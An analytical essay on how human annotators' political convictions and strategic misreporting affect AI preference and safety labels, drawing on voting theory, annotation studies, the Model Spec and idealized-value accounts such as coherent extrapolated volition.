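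Robert Nozick concluded that society may choose only among the options that people's rights leave open. Allan Gibbard proposed letting people trade their rights away, so the two men could agree that the prude will read the book. Sen objected that this always sacrifices personal choice to meddling, and that a man with liberal principles might refuse the deal. Chang answers that if either man refuses, the preference is no longer unanimous, and that in Gibbard's scheme a man's meddling outweighs only his own personal preferences. That reply seems right for two people who can make a contract, but it doesn't justify an annotator restricting what millions of users can read, because those users haven't agreed to any deal.

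Developers can at least make the question clear. They can ask "Which answer would you want if you had asked this?" or "Which answer should the chatbot give to anyone who asks?" An annotator who is asked the first question but chooses the answer she wants others to read is reporting a personal preference she doesn't have. If she is asked the second, her conviction about what others should read is what the developers want to learn. If the form asks only which answer is better, she can sincerely interpret it either way. Many people may interpret it the second way without prompting. In the ultimatum-game experiments, participants rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, even if only other people would face it.

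### Whose convictions the labels represent

A developer values an annotator's conviction as evidence of what other people want, unless it is building a model only for its own annotators. So even sincere labels can mislead the developer if the annotators are a skewed sample. The college chatbot has this problem as well as the one about intensity, because its customers are richer than the students who need advice.

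Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. They recommend that developers define the population they want to represent, recruit annotators by quota, and record enough about them to correct imbalances afterward. Such corrections can reverse a result. Suppose the population is half urban and half rural, but 80 of 100 annotators live in cities. If 60 of the urban annotators and 4 of the 20 rural ones prefer answer A to answer B, A wins with 64%. Weighting the two groups equally lowers A's share to 47.5%, so B wins.

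Reweighting also lets a rural annotator who lies distort the result more, since each rural annotator's label now counts four times as much as an urban one's. It relies on what annotators disclose about themselves, which they could misreport too. Someone still has to choose which population the labels should represent. On immigration, a country's citizens, the chatbot's users and would-be migrants might want very different answers.

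Outsiders can seldom check whether a developer has done any of this. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Chalkidis (2025), which found that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained those annotators. Without that information, a developer's claim that its model reflects "human preferences" on a political question deserves little weight, even if every annotator was honest. A representative sample would not solve everything either, because if 80% of all applicants had high incomes, a representative group of annotators would still vote down the Pell Grant information.

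### A defense of strategic voting

Borda reportedly said he intended his voting scheme only for honest men. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees 2006) argues that democrats should worry much less about strategic voters. If that is right, an annotator who misreports to get the model she wants may have done nothing wrong.

Dowding and van Hees first address the charge that manipulation is dishonest. In the 2000 US presidential election, some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore because they thought Nader could not win and wanted to stop George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees compare these voters to someone who buys beer because she can't afford champagne. They call this sincere manipulation because the voters supported Gore in order to make Gore win, whereas in insincere manipulation people support one option to bring about another. They prove that under plurality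 rule, where the option with the most first places wins, any group that can gain by misreporting can do so sincerely.

That defense does not cover the two annotators who buried the even-handed answer. They wanted B to win and already ranked it first, so they could not manipulate sincerely and had to lie about A and C. Dowding and van Hees show that a rule protects against insincere manipulation only if the winner stays the same whenever some voters switch to rankings that have that winner on top. The Borda count fails this condition. B wins when the two annotators report B, C, A, but A wins if they switch to their true ranking, which also has B on top.

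The other charge is that manipulation makes collective decisions opaque. Dowding and van Hees take up five objections by the economist Mark Satterthwaite:

- Skilled voters gain an advantage over ignorant ones.
- People waste effort on finding out what others want.
- They have a reason to hide their own preferences.
- Politicians' voting records become harder to interpret.
- Outcomes become harder to predict.

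Dowding and van Hees mainly answer that unequal information causes most of the trouble, and that the chance to vote strategically encourages citizens to learn how the system works, find out what others think and build coalitions. They add that people can hide their preferences even in a two-candidate race, where strategic voting is impossible, and that constituents mostly need to know how politicians vote, whatever those politicians privately believe. They consider unpredictability perhaps the strongest of these objections, and they concede that manipulation could be very harmful in some cases.

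Little of this answer carries over to data labeling. Annotators who work alone on items someone else chose don't debate each other or form coalitions, so they get few of the civic benefits. The point about politicians counts against strategic annotators, because a developer trying to learn preferences does need to know what annotators privately think, since it will use their labels to predict what people want on prompts nobody has labeled. Unless the developer has given annotators authority to decide how the model should behave, they also lack a voter's freedom to do as she likes with her vote, because they have agreed to report their preferences for pay.

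Strategic voting could still lead to better outcomes. Dowding and van Hees cite simulations by Aki Lehtinen in which manipulating some well-known voting rules raised voters' average satisfaction over a series of decisions. That could happen in the Pell Grant case, where a minority cares far more than the majority. But the paper *Vote with your head* analyzes two kinds of manipulation and finds that neither makes everyone better off than sincere voting would. Some voters gain and others lose, and in the model by Feffer and colleagues the minority loses.

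An annotator has a more sympathetic excuse for exaggerating if she thinks people with her views are underrepresented among the annotators, because exaggerating might bring the model closer to what the whole population wants. But her label is still a misreport, and it helps only if she is right about who the other annotators are and they aren't exaggerating for the same reason.

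## When the goal is to apply a written policy

A company that moderates hate speech usually has a policy already, and it hires annotators to apply that policy whether or not they like it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation. This approach discourages annotators from answering from their own beliefs and has them all encode a single belief, which the developer states in the guidelines. An engineer training a moderation model would choose it. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ would instead choose descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to answer from their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a very detailed survey.

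Disagreement between annotators can be a finding in a descriptive dataset. In a prescriptive one, Röttger and colleagues treat it as a call to action, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

To show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

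| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators, and $P_e$ is the agreement they would reach by assigning the same mix of labels at random. The table implies that $P_e$ was about 0.67 in the descriptive group, so its 74% agreement was only a little better than chance.

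The control group was asked a question about criteria, yet its members agreed with each other no more than people reporting their feelings did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. A developer who writes "mark harmful texts" and adds a one-line definition will therefore probably collect personal opinions, whatever the developer intended. However, the experiment measures only agreement, and twenty people who misread a guideline in the same way would also get a high kappa.

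### Misreading, refusing and filling a gap

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is a real policy that conflicts with some people's morals. In one of its examples, reproduced in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and dwelling on the need to justify the business ethically violates the policy.

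Many people think it is wrong to sell cigarettes, and an annotator who agrees could sincerely find the moralizing answer better. Her choice would be a good label if the goal were to learn which answer she prefers, but it is an error if the developer wants to know which answer complies with the Model Spec, just as it would be if she had hit the wrong key.

An annotator's motive affects how easily the developer can remove the error. Suppose five annotators label each item and the developer takes the majority label. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of items by accident, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Now suppose 60% of the available annotators share a conviction against a rule and always label according to that conviction, while the rest apply the rule correctly. A random panel of five then returns the wrong label on about 68% of the items where the conviction conflicts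 with the rule.

An annotator's convictions can lead her away from a policy in three ways, and the even-handed answer about immigration can illustrate all three. Under the narrow guidelines described earlier, a text is harmful only if it helps someone injure people or insults a group, so the answer is not harmful.

An annotator may misread the guidelines, for instance by taking "harmful" to mean bad for society. Better training or a clearer sentence in the guidelines would probably fix that.

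She may understand the guidelines perfectly and refuse to apply them, which makes her label a strategic misreport. Clearer wording would do nothing here.

An annotator may also have to fill a gap in the guidelines. Suppose an answer mentions that some voters blame immigrants for crime, and the guidelines don't specify whether reporting an insult to a group counts as insulting it. The annotator has to decide, and her politics will probably influence her decision. Her label can't yet be an error, because the developer hasn't decided what the correct label is.

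In practice these cases run together, because someone who dislikes a rule has a reason to find it unclear.

### What a vague rule leaves open

H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but the word alone doesn't settle whether the ban covers bicycles or roller skates. The word "harmful" leaves many more cases unsettled than "vehicle" does. Röttger and colleagues observe that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation, and that gaps in guidelines force annotators to use their personal judgment.

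*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much discretion annotators have. Given a list of principles and two answers to the same prompt, it checks which answer, if either, each principle supports. There is consensus if at least one principle supports an answer and none supports the other, conflict if two principles support different answers, and indifference if none supports either. Only consensus determines the label. In a conflict, the annotator decides which principle takes priority, and under indifference she can choose whichever answer she prefers.

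The researchers applied this scheme to two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of an Anthropic dataset. Neither came with a complete list of principles, so they borrowed 21 from an earlier project, including "avoid racism and sexism" and "protect free speech". OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer fitted each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the answer pairs.

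When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, annotators tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They tended to choose against free speech, helpfulness and obedience. No principle prevailed every time, and the pattern is unsurprising in data collected to make a model less harmful. But it amounts to a ranking of political values, and it emerged from many separate choices between two answers. An annotator who compares the even-handed immigration answer with a refusal may be influencing how free speech ranks without knowing it.

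Longer or more precise guidelines are of limited help. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but may leave more cases that no principle covers.

In pairs with consensus, where the principles left nothing to decide, Buyl and colleagues found that human labels went against the consensus 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% of the time for the general preference labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. They call such labels arbitrary and compare current practice to a kangaroo court. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on the philosophy of interpretation and describes these labels as cases of misreading or ignoring the text.

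The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, so it is too harsh to say that they misread or ignored them. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

The choice of judge also matters. When GPT-4o itself labeled the Anthropic pairs, it departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, since its own judgments had defined that consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet departed from it 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. Some of the 28.9% may therefore reflect a difference between how people and GPT-4o read the same principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle such as "reject cruelty" can take judgment. The 28.9% figure gives a rough idea of how far labels collected without a policy will depart from one chosen afterward, but it doesn't measure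 disobedience.

When the policy leaves a gap, an annotator should work out what the developer would most likely decide, given the rest of the policy and its apparent purpose. The developer is trying to extend its own standard, so this is better than answering from her own convictions. Ronald Dworkin wanted judges to do something similar, reaching decisions that fit a unified interpretation of the law's principles. If the developer deliberately leaves a gap to its annotators, though, its goal on that point has changed to learning their preferences, and they should answer from their own convictions.

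Judges also explain their decisions, and higher courts can overrule them, whereas a label comes without reasons and usually can't be appealed. Buyl and colleagues note that the judgment behind a label can affect millions of conversations once the model is in use. Razeghi adds that when principles don't decide a case, someone still has to, whether in the annotators' instructions, in a tie-breaking rule or in the way the developer combines labels, and that no one can tell from the finished dataset where that happened. When the guidelines don't cover a case, the most useful response is often to say so instead of labeling it, but few labeling forms allow this.

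### Breaking a rule into factual questions

A developer could try to remove judgment by asking annotators only about facts and letting software compute the verdict, as in the earlier example of the satirical sketch at a border crossing. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that this changes the verdicts.

The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog policy and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each rule listed three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them. For instance, a comment broke the forum's guidelines if it was threatening, used obscene language, or was negative about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic.

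One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and software counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the rule, then said whether the item broke it and which features justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group labeled each item. Across the whole study, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

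The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. On average, the gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The share of items that the two groups labeled significantly differently ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and was 63% among the meals that people disagreed on most. For 11 of the 12 features, people who had read the rule were also less likely to report that the feature was present.

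Missing context could have explained this, since "high skin exposure" means one thing at the office and another at a party. So a third group was told the purpose of the factual questions, such as deciding whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, before answering them. Their answers still differed from those of people who had judged violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether someone broke a rule, because a mistaken finding of guilt could hurt someone in a way that a mistaken factual answer would not.

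The difference carried over to models. Those trained on the factual answers predicted too many violations when tested against people's direct judgments. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

An annotator may sincerely say that a comment contains an insult, and be equally sincere in letting it pass if asked instead whether it breaks the forum's guidelines. A developer who suspects annotators of bending a rule might compute the "correct" verdict from factual answers and compare it with people's direct verdicts. The direct verdicts will be more lenient, but that may have nothing to do with politics.

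It is harder to say which verdict is the right one. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that it is the direct one, because such a system is meant to reproduce human judgment, though they leave open whether judging the facts first might be the right way to apply a rule. A developer should collect direct verdicts if it wants its policy applied the way sensible people would apply it, but should prefer the computed ones if it wrote "any of these three features is a violation" and meant it literally.

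The headline numbers make the evidence for chatbots look stronger than it is. Forum comments, the material most like a chatbot's answers, showed the smallest effect, and the study didn't examine annotators' political views. The researchers also chose items in which at least one of the features was arguably present, so ordinary data would probably contain fewer borderline cases.

### Recording which guideline applied

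Another approach is to let the annotator make the judgment but have her record what she based it on. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Let Guidelines Guide You* that a label alone doesn't show whether she followed the guidelines or her own criteria.

Annotators who are asked for the label and the guideline together, as in an earlier project on antisemitic posts, can still decide on the label first and then look for a guideline to fit it. An annotator who wants the immigration answer labeled "harmful" would cite the rule against insulting a group.

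Ruggeri and colleagues try to remove the shortcut by hiding the labels. Annotators see only the guidelines, reworded to omit any mention of labels, and select the guidelines that apply to a text. The developer then uses a fixed table to convert each selection into a label.

In a test of this approach, annotators used 12 guidelines to classify 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. Two annotators chose labels in the usual way, and two chose guidelines instead. Agreement on the resulting labels was measured with a chance-corrected score on which 1 is perfect. The pair choosing labels scored 0.54 and 0.62 on the two halves of the data, and the pair choosing guidelines scored 0.46 and 0.58. Choosing guidelines took about two and a half times as long.

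The annotators who gave only labels reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. That may be harmless if they had absorbed the rules, but we can't tell from their labels whether they had. The other pair cited different guidelines for 115 sentences, and in 66 of those cases both choices led to the same label. Four people are too few for firm conclusions about annotators in general, but the example shows that matching labels can hide different readings of a policy.

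Hiding the labels would do little to stop a determined partisan, since anyone can guess that the guideline "insults a group" leads to the label "harmful". But if she cites that guideline for an even-handed answer, she has made a specific claim that a reviewer can check against the text. The method would also need an option for "no guideline applies". Otherwise, annotators would have to cite a guideline even when the policy doesn't cover the case.

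### Refusing openly or in secret

Jurors sometimes acquit a defendant who they believe broke the law, because they think the law is unjust. This is called jury nullification. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped others escape from slavery. A century later, all-white juries in the South used the same power to acquit white men who had murdered black people.

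Juries can nullify partly because they don't have to explain themselves. Balagopalan and colleagues note that courts don't usually ask them to report their factual findings before the verdict. An annotator who silently overrides a policy doesn't have to explain herself either, but comparing her to a juror makes the override look more defensible than it is. Courts have long accepted that they can't punish jurors for an acquittal, whereas nobody has given annotators a similar right to overrule a developer. An acquittal frees one defendant, while a label helps determine a model's answers to strangers. Nullification also works only in the defendant's favor, but a mislabel can push a model in any direction.

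Conscientious refusal is a better model for an annotator who can't accept a rule. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished it, as when a pacifist tells the draft board that he will not serve, from conscientious evasion, in which someone breaks the rule covertly. An annotator who refuses leaves a label missing, while one who evades adds a false label to the dataset. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators object to the policy on immigration answers and the other 70 apply it correctly. If the 30 decline the item and say why, the developer has 70 correct labels and knows that 30 annotators object to the policy. If they mislabel it, the developer sees a 70-to-30 split on a question the policy had already settled, and may conclude that the guidelines are unclear.

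Open refusal has a cost of its own, because it changes who is left. Where the policy is clear, this does no harm, since everyone who applies it should give the same label. But where the policy has gaps, the people who stay will fill them, and they are the ones who had no objection to it. (If the developer were trying to learn preferences, losing the objectors would be a disaster.)

Annotators also have little reason to be open about their objections if skipping an item costs them money. Silent mislabeling carries some risk, because developers often include test items with known answers, but an objector can follow the policy on anything that looks like a test. A developer who prefers honest refusals has to let annotators decline items without losing pay.

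Secret mislabeling may not always be morally wrong. For example, a government might build a chatbot and tell annotators to mark all criticism of the president as harmful. An annotator who marks such criticism "not harmful" is misreporting, and her labels are errors relative to the policy, but she may still be doing the right thing.

### Written specifications and AI graders

Developers can avoid much of this by having an AI grader apply the policy. Human convictions still enter through whoever writes the policy, as in Constitutional AI, and they can enter elsewhere.

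Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens of people have contributed text. A broad group from several departments must approve final updates. The document contains hard rules and a larger set of defaults, of which users can override only the defaults. It also provides worked examples and lists of things to weigh in gray areas. OpenAI compares it to a constitution that needs something like case law, because no text can anticipate every case, and concedes that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

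*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks whether its models comply with its Model Spec. The procedure tests models rather than producing training labels, but it shows where people are still involved. For each of 596 prompts, GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the model's answer and a short rubric that explains what compliance means for that prompt. It scores the answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

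In theory the Model Spec should be enough without the rubrics, but Guo and Wolfe found that the rubrics made grading more accurate. Researchers wrote the rubrics with the help of AI models and reviewed each one by hand. People also labeled hypothetical answers as compliant or not, and if the rubric led to a different verdict, a further review decided whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. This is prescriptive annotation in a pure form, since a human label can be overruled if it conflicts with the policy.

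A reviewer who disapproves of tobacco companies could still let that view influence a rubric. The view would then affect the score of every answer to that prompt, from every model tested. But a rubric is in writing, so a colleague can read it and object.

Anthropic's earlier method gave the drafters of its principles a less visible kind of influence. According to a company statement that Buyl and colleagues quote, the model drew one principle from the list each time it compared two answers. If every principle had an equal chance, a concern that appeared in three principles would come up three times as often as one that appeared in only one. By repeating a concern, the drafters gave it more weight, perhaps without intending to. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer. It explains the reasons behind its guidance and relies mostly on the model's judgment, with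 only a few absolute rules, so whoever or whatever applies it has a lot to interpret.

AI graders have leanings that affect how they interpret a policy. Buyl and colleagues examined how GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between answers when principles conflicted. All three tended to rank supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. On the Anthropic data, their rankings reversed the human annotators' order for 35% to 53% of pairs of principles. These models date from 2024, and newer graders may rank the principles differently. But a grader's leanings come from its training, including human labels, so an annotator's convictions can influence how the grader fills gaps in a policy she never read.

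## When the goal is what people would value on reflection

People's preferences and a developer's written policy can both rest on mistakes. A developer who worries about this may aim instead for what people would value on reflection, or for what is right. The developer then treats annotators' labels as evidence that can be wrong even when the annotators are honest.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition, what he wants in a deeper sense, is box B.

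An annotator who prefers a refusal to an even-handed answer about immigration might be in Fred's position. To find out, the developer must first specify what reflection would change about her. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several answers.

### Preferences, interests and values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with.

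| Goal | The system does what... | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I tell it to do | A literal reading can be disastrous, as King Midas found |
| Expressed intentions | I mean it to do | I may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | my behavior shows I prefer | I may choose things that hurt me, or want to control other people |
| Informed preferences | I would want if I were rational and informed | Rational, informed people can still want to harm others |
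| Interests | is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | People disagree about which values, and about who should choose them |

Gabriel also objects that preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little may learn to want little. An immigrant annotator who is used to insults might mark an answer "not harmful" even though she would object to it if people had treated her better. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, partly for this reason.

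Informed preferences, interests and values are all idealized targets, but they can favor different answers. A chatbot user with strong views on immigration might want to read only his own side's arguments even if he knew every relevant fact, but hearing both sides might be in his interest. Morally, the chatbot may also have to treat immigrants with some respect, regardless of what he wants or what is good for him.

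Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, but he concedes that in practice it has to align with people's beliefs about value, because nobody can consult value itself. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls his definition of values too vague to use. It instead defines values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are merely means to something else. Developers can ask annotators about these criteria. If an annotator chooses the refusal, her label alone would only train the chatbot to refuse. But when asked, she might say she wanted the chatbot to treat immigrants with respect, and the developer could then look for an even-handed answer that does so.

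### Ideal advisers

Some philosophers define a person's good as what a better version of that person would advise. In Peter Railton's account, as Zhuang (2025) summarizes it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of her would want her actual self to desire it. The definition refers to her actual self because the two versions can need different things. A fully informed annotator would have no use for a chatbot that explains the economics of immigration, since she would already know the subject, but she might well want her actual self to read the explanation.

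Michael Smith applied the same device to morality in his book *The Moral Problem*. According to Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Smith explains what is right in terms of what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Smith favors an "advice model", in which people have reason to do what their rational selves would advise. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the rival "example model", in which they have reason to do what they would be moved to do if they were rational. An annotator imagining a wiser version of herself would have to know whether to choose the answer her wiser self would enjoy reading or the one her wiser self would recommend to ordinary users. The advice model fits better for a chatbot whose answers ordinary users will read.

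Smith also claimed that we have some reason to expect fully rational people to converge on the same desires. If annotators from both ends of politics would want the same thing from a chatbot once they were fully rational, the immigration answer has one correct label. If they would still disagree, the developer has to decide whose ideal self to match. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith did not adequately justify his confidence in this convergence. On a related point, Smith (2024) says in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* that the book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticize what people want for its own sake, and he offers a new one based on the nature of agency.

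Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for a future superintelligence, but it is also the most detailed description of an idealized target for a whole population. The superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so CEV is not a majority vote. The superintelligence would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

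Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes it as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and nobody can compute it for a labeling project either.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that preferences are the wrong target, but they propose replacing them with standards suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with an ideal self. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They also criticize developers for mistaking people's judgments about a particular norm for their preferences all things considered. An annotator might prefer a refusal and still think that a good assistant would answer the question. Annotators' labels are evidence of what the parties might agree to until the parties have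 agreed on a written standard, after which annotators are applying a policy.

### Honest and wrong, or dishonest and right

Suppose an annotator marks the immigration answer "harmful" because she mistakenly believes that reading such answers makes people more hostile to their immigrant neighbors. Her label is sincere, but she would change it if she knew the truth. A developer trying to learn her present preferences should count the label in full. A developer trying to learn what she would value on reflection should not, for the same reason that Fred's friend shouldn't give him box A.

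A colleague who shares her belief but marks the answer "not harmful" to protect his pay has given the correct label. But the label is of little use as evidence, because he would have given it even if the answer did make readers hostile. His labels show the developer what he expects reviewers to want.

A political conviction therefore counts here to the extent that it helps the annotator find the right answer, unlike when the developer wants to learn preferences. Someone whose politics come from years of work with refugees may notice a slur that others miss, but an annotator whose politics were shaped by a false rumor may feel just as certain about slurs that aren't there.

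### Nine annotators with the same politics

If every annotator can be wrong, one remedy is to ask several. The Condorcet Jury Theorem gives conditions under which a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members. In the simplest version, there are two possible answers, each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent.

Suppose nine annotators label an item and each has a 0.6 probability of being right. At least five must be right for the majority to be right, so the probability is

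$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.6^k \, 0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73$$

With 101 annotators it would be about 98%. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) therefore thinks that reducing labels to a single yes or no may be defensible when they serve as evidence about an objective fact.

The gain depends on people making different mistakes. If all nine annotators share an ideology that determines their answers, and those answers are right on 60% of items, the majority is also right on 60% of items, no better than one annotator alone. Five such people on a panel of nine are enough to produce this result, because they always form the majority.

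A smaller bloc also lowers accuracy. If four of the nine annotators follow the ideology and the other five judge independently, the majority is right about 62% of the time. If the four partisans instead split evenly between two opposed ideologies and always contradict each other, their labels cancel, the independent five decide, and accuracy rises to 68%. So a developer with an idealized target has a reason to recruit annotators from across the political spectrum, which is to make their errors cancel, whereas a developer studying preferences wants a panel that mirrors the population. These aims could require different panels. If a population is 80% conservative, a representative panel would have four conservatives for every liberal, but a panel with equal numbers might cancel errors better.

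Real annotators probably fall somewhere between full independence and perfect correlation. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the two groups' ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotyping did not differ significantly. People with similar politics also often disagreed with each other. Chance-corrected agreement about toxicity was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

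Those agreement figures are for toxicity, where politics didn't matter much, so they can't show how closely partisans agree with their own side on a question that divides them. Disagreement within a group also doesn't prove that its members judge independently, because they could share one bias and differ about everything else.

### Voting against one's own evidence

The usual proofs of the jury theorem also assume that people vote sincerely. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that voting sincerely can be irrational even when everyone wants the group to get the right answer. In their model, sincere voting by everyone is not in general a Nash equilibrium, so someone could serve the shared goal better by voting differently.

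A small example shows how this works. Suppose half the texts in a batch are harmful because they contain a coded insult to immigrants, and three annotators check each text separately. Each annotator notices something suspicious in 90% of the texts with the insult and 40% of the texts without it. The developer takes the majority label.

An annotator who notices something suspicious should believe there is a 69% probability that the text is harmful. But her label affects the result only if the other two annotators disagree, which means one of them noticed something and the other didn't. If two of the three annotators noticed something and one didn't, the probability that the text is harmful is only 46%. So when her label matters, "not harmful" is the better guess, whether or not she noticed anything.

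If all three annotators label sincerely, the majority is right on 81% of texts. If she marks everything "not harmful" and the others remain sincere, the majority is right on 82.5%. Many of her labels are then strategic misreports, but she wants exactly what the developer wants, and her strategy makes the majority more accurate.

Her lie is also risky, because if a second annotator does the same, the majority label is always "not harmful" and is right only half the time. To lie usefully, she needs to know the aggregation rule, the error rates and what her colleagues are doing, and annotators who work alone rarely know any of these. The developer could do better by marking a text "harmful" only when all three annotators do. Sincere labels would then give the right result on about 83% of texts, and no annotator could improve on that by lying alone.

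Partisans could use this argument as an excuse, since anyone can claim to be correcting for other people's errors. The claim is only as credible as the annotator's information about those errors. In the example, the argument applies to every text in the batch, so it gives the annotator no reason to change only her labels for answers that offend her politics.

### No answer key

The main objection to an idealized target is that nobody can check the answer. Test items with known answers work for a written policy, but nobody has such items for what people would value on reflection, so nobody can verify the 60% in the calculations above.

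The chance that an annotator is right could be below one half. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, holds that moral judgments can be true or false and that current moralities could be wrong in quite general ways. If nine independent annotators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 27% of the time. With 101 annotators this falls to about 2%, so hiring more people would make the labels less accurate even though they would look more reliable.

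Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement in a person, and that decision can depend on the same values that the process was supposed to discover. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who would rather buy a grand piano than give $10,000 to a malaria charity, although he knows that the money would probably save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would donate, which seems like an improvement to many people. But Denny could also more vividly imagine playing the piano every evening for thirty years, so whoever chooses what he pictures largely determines the result.

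Gabriel similarly argues that to align AI with informed preferences, a developer has to correct the preferences it observes, not just report them. Data alone can't determine how to correct them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) on inferring what people want from what they do. Behavior depends both on people's preferences and on how badly they pursue them, and the same behavior fits many combinations of the two. Even favoring simpler explanations doesn't single out the plausible ones. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators mark the immigration answer "harmful". From the same labels, one developer could conclude that they value immigrants' dignity and judged the answer correctly, and another that they value open debate and overestimated the danger.

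Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also depends on value judgments. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers choose the starting point, although he hopes that humanity's extrapolated wishes could then rewrite the procedure. According to Arbital's account, even terms like "know more" seem value-laden.

### How far the replies go

One reply is to extrapolate only a short distance. Yudkowsky measures that distance by how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person. Fred's wish for box B is a short extrapolation because he would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. If the extrapolation were long, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping other people should keep to short distances, partly because humans are too inclined to meddle in each other's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still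 disagrees, they should accept his decision.

A developer can follow this rule with real annotators. It can tell the annotator who fears hostile readers what is known about those readers, and ask her to label the answer again. If she changes her label, the developer has her authority for the correction, but otherwise it should not change the label on her behalf. This meets much of the objection, since the annotator herself checks the answer. But it works best for factual mistakes. A lifelong supporter of slavery might have heard every argument against it and kept his view, and idealized targets appeal to people largely because they are supposed to correct errors like that.

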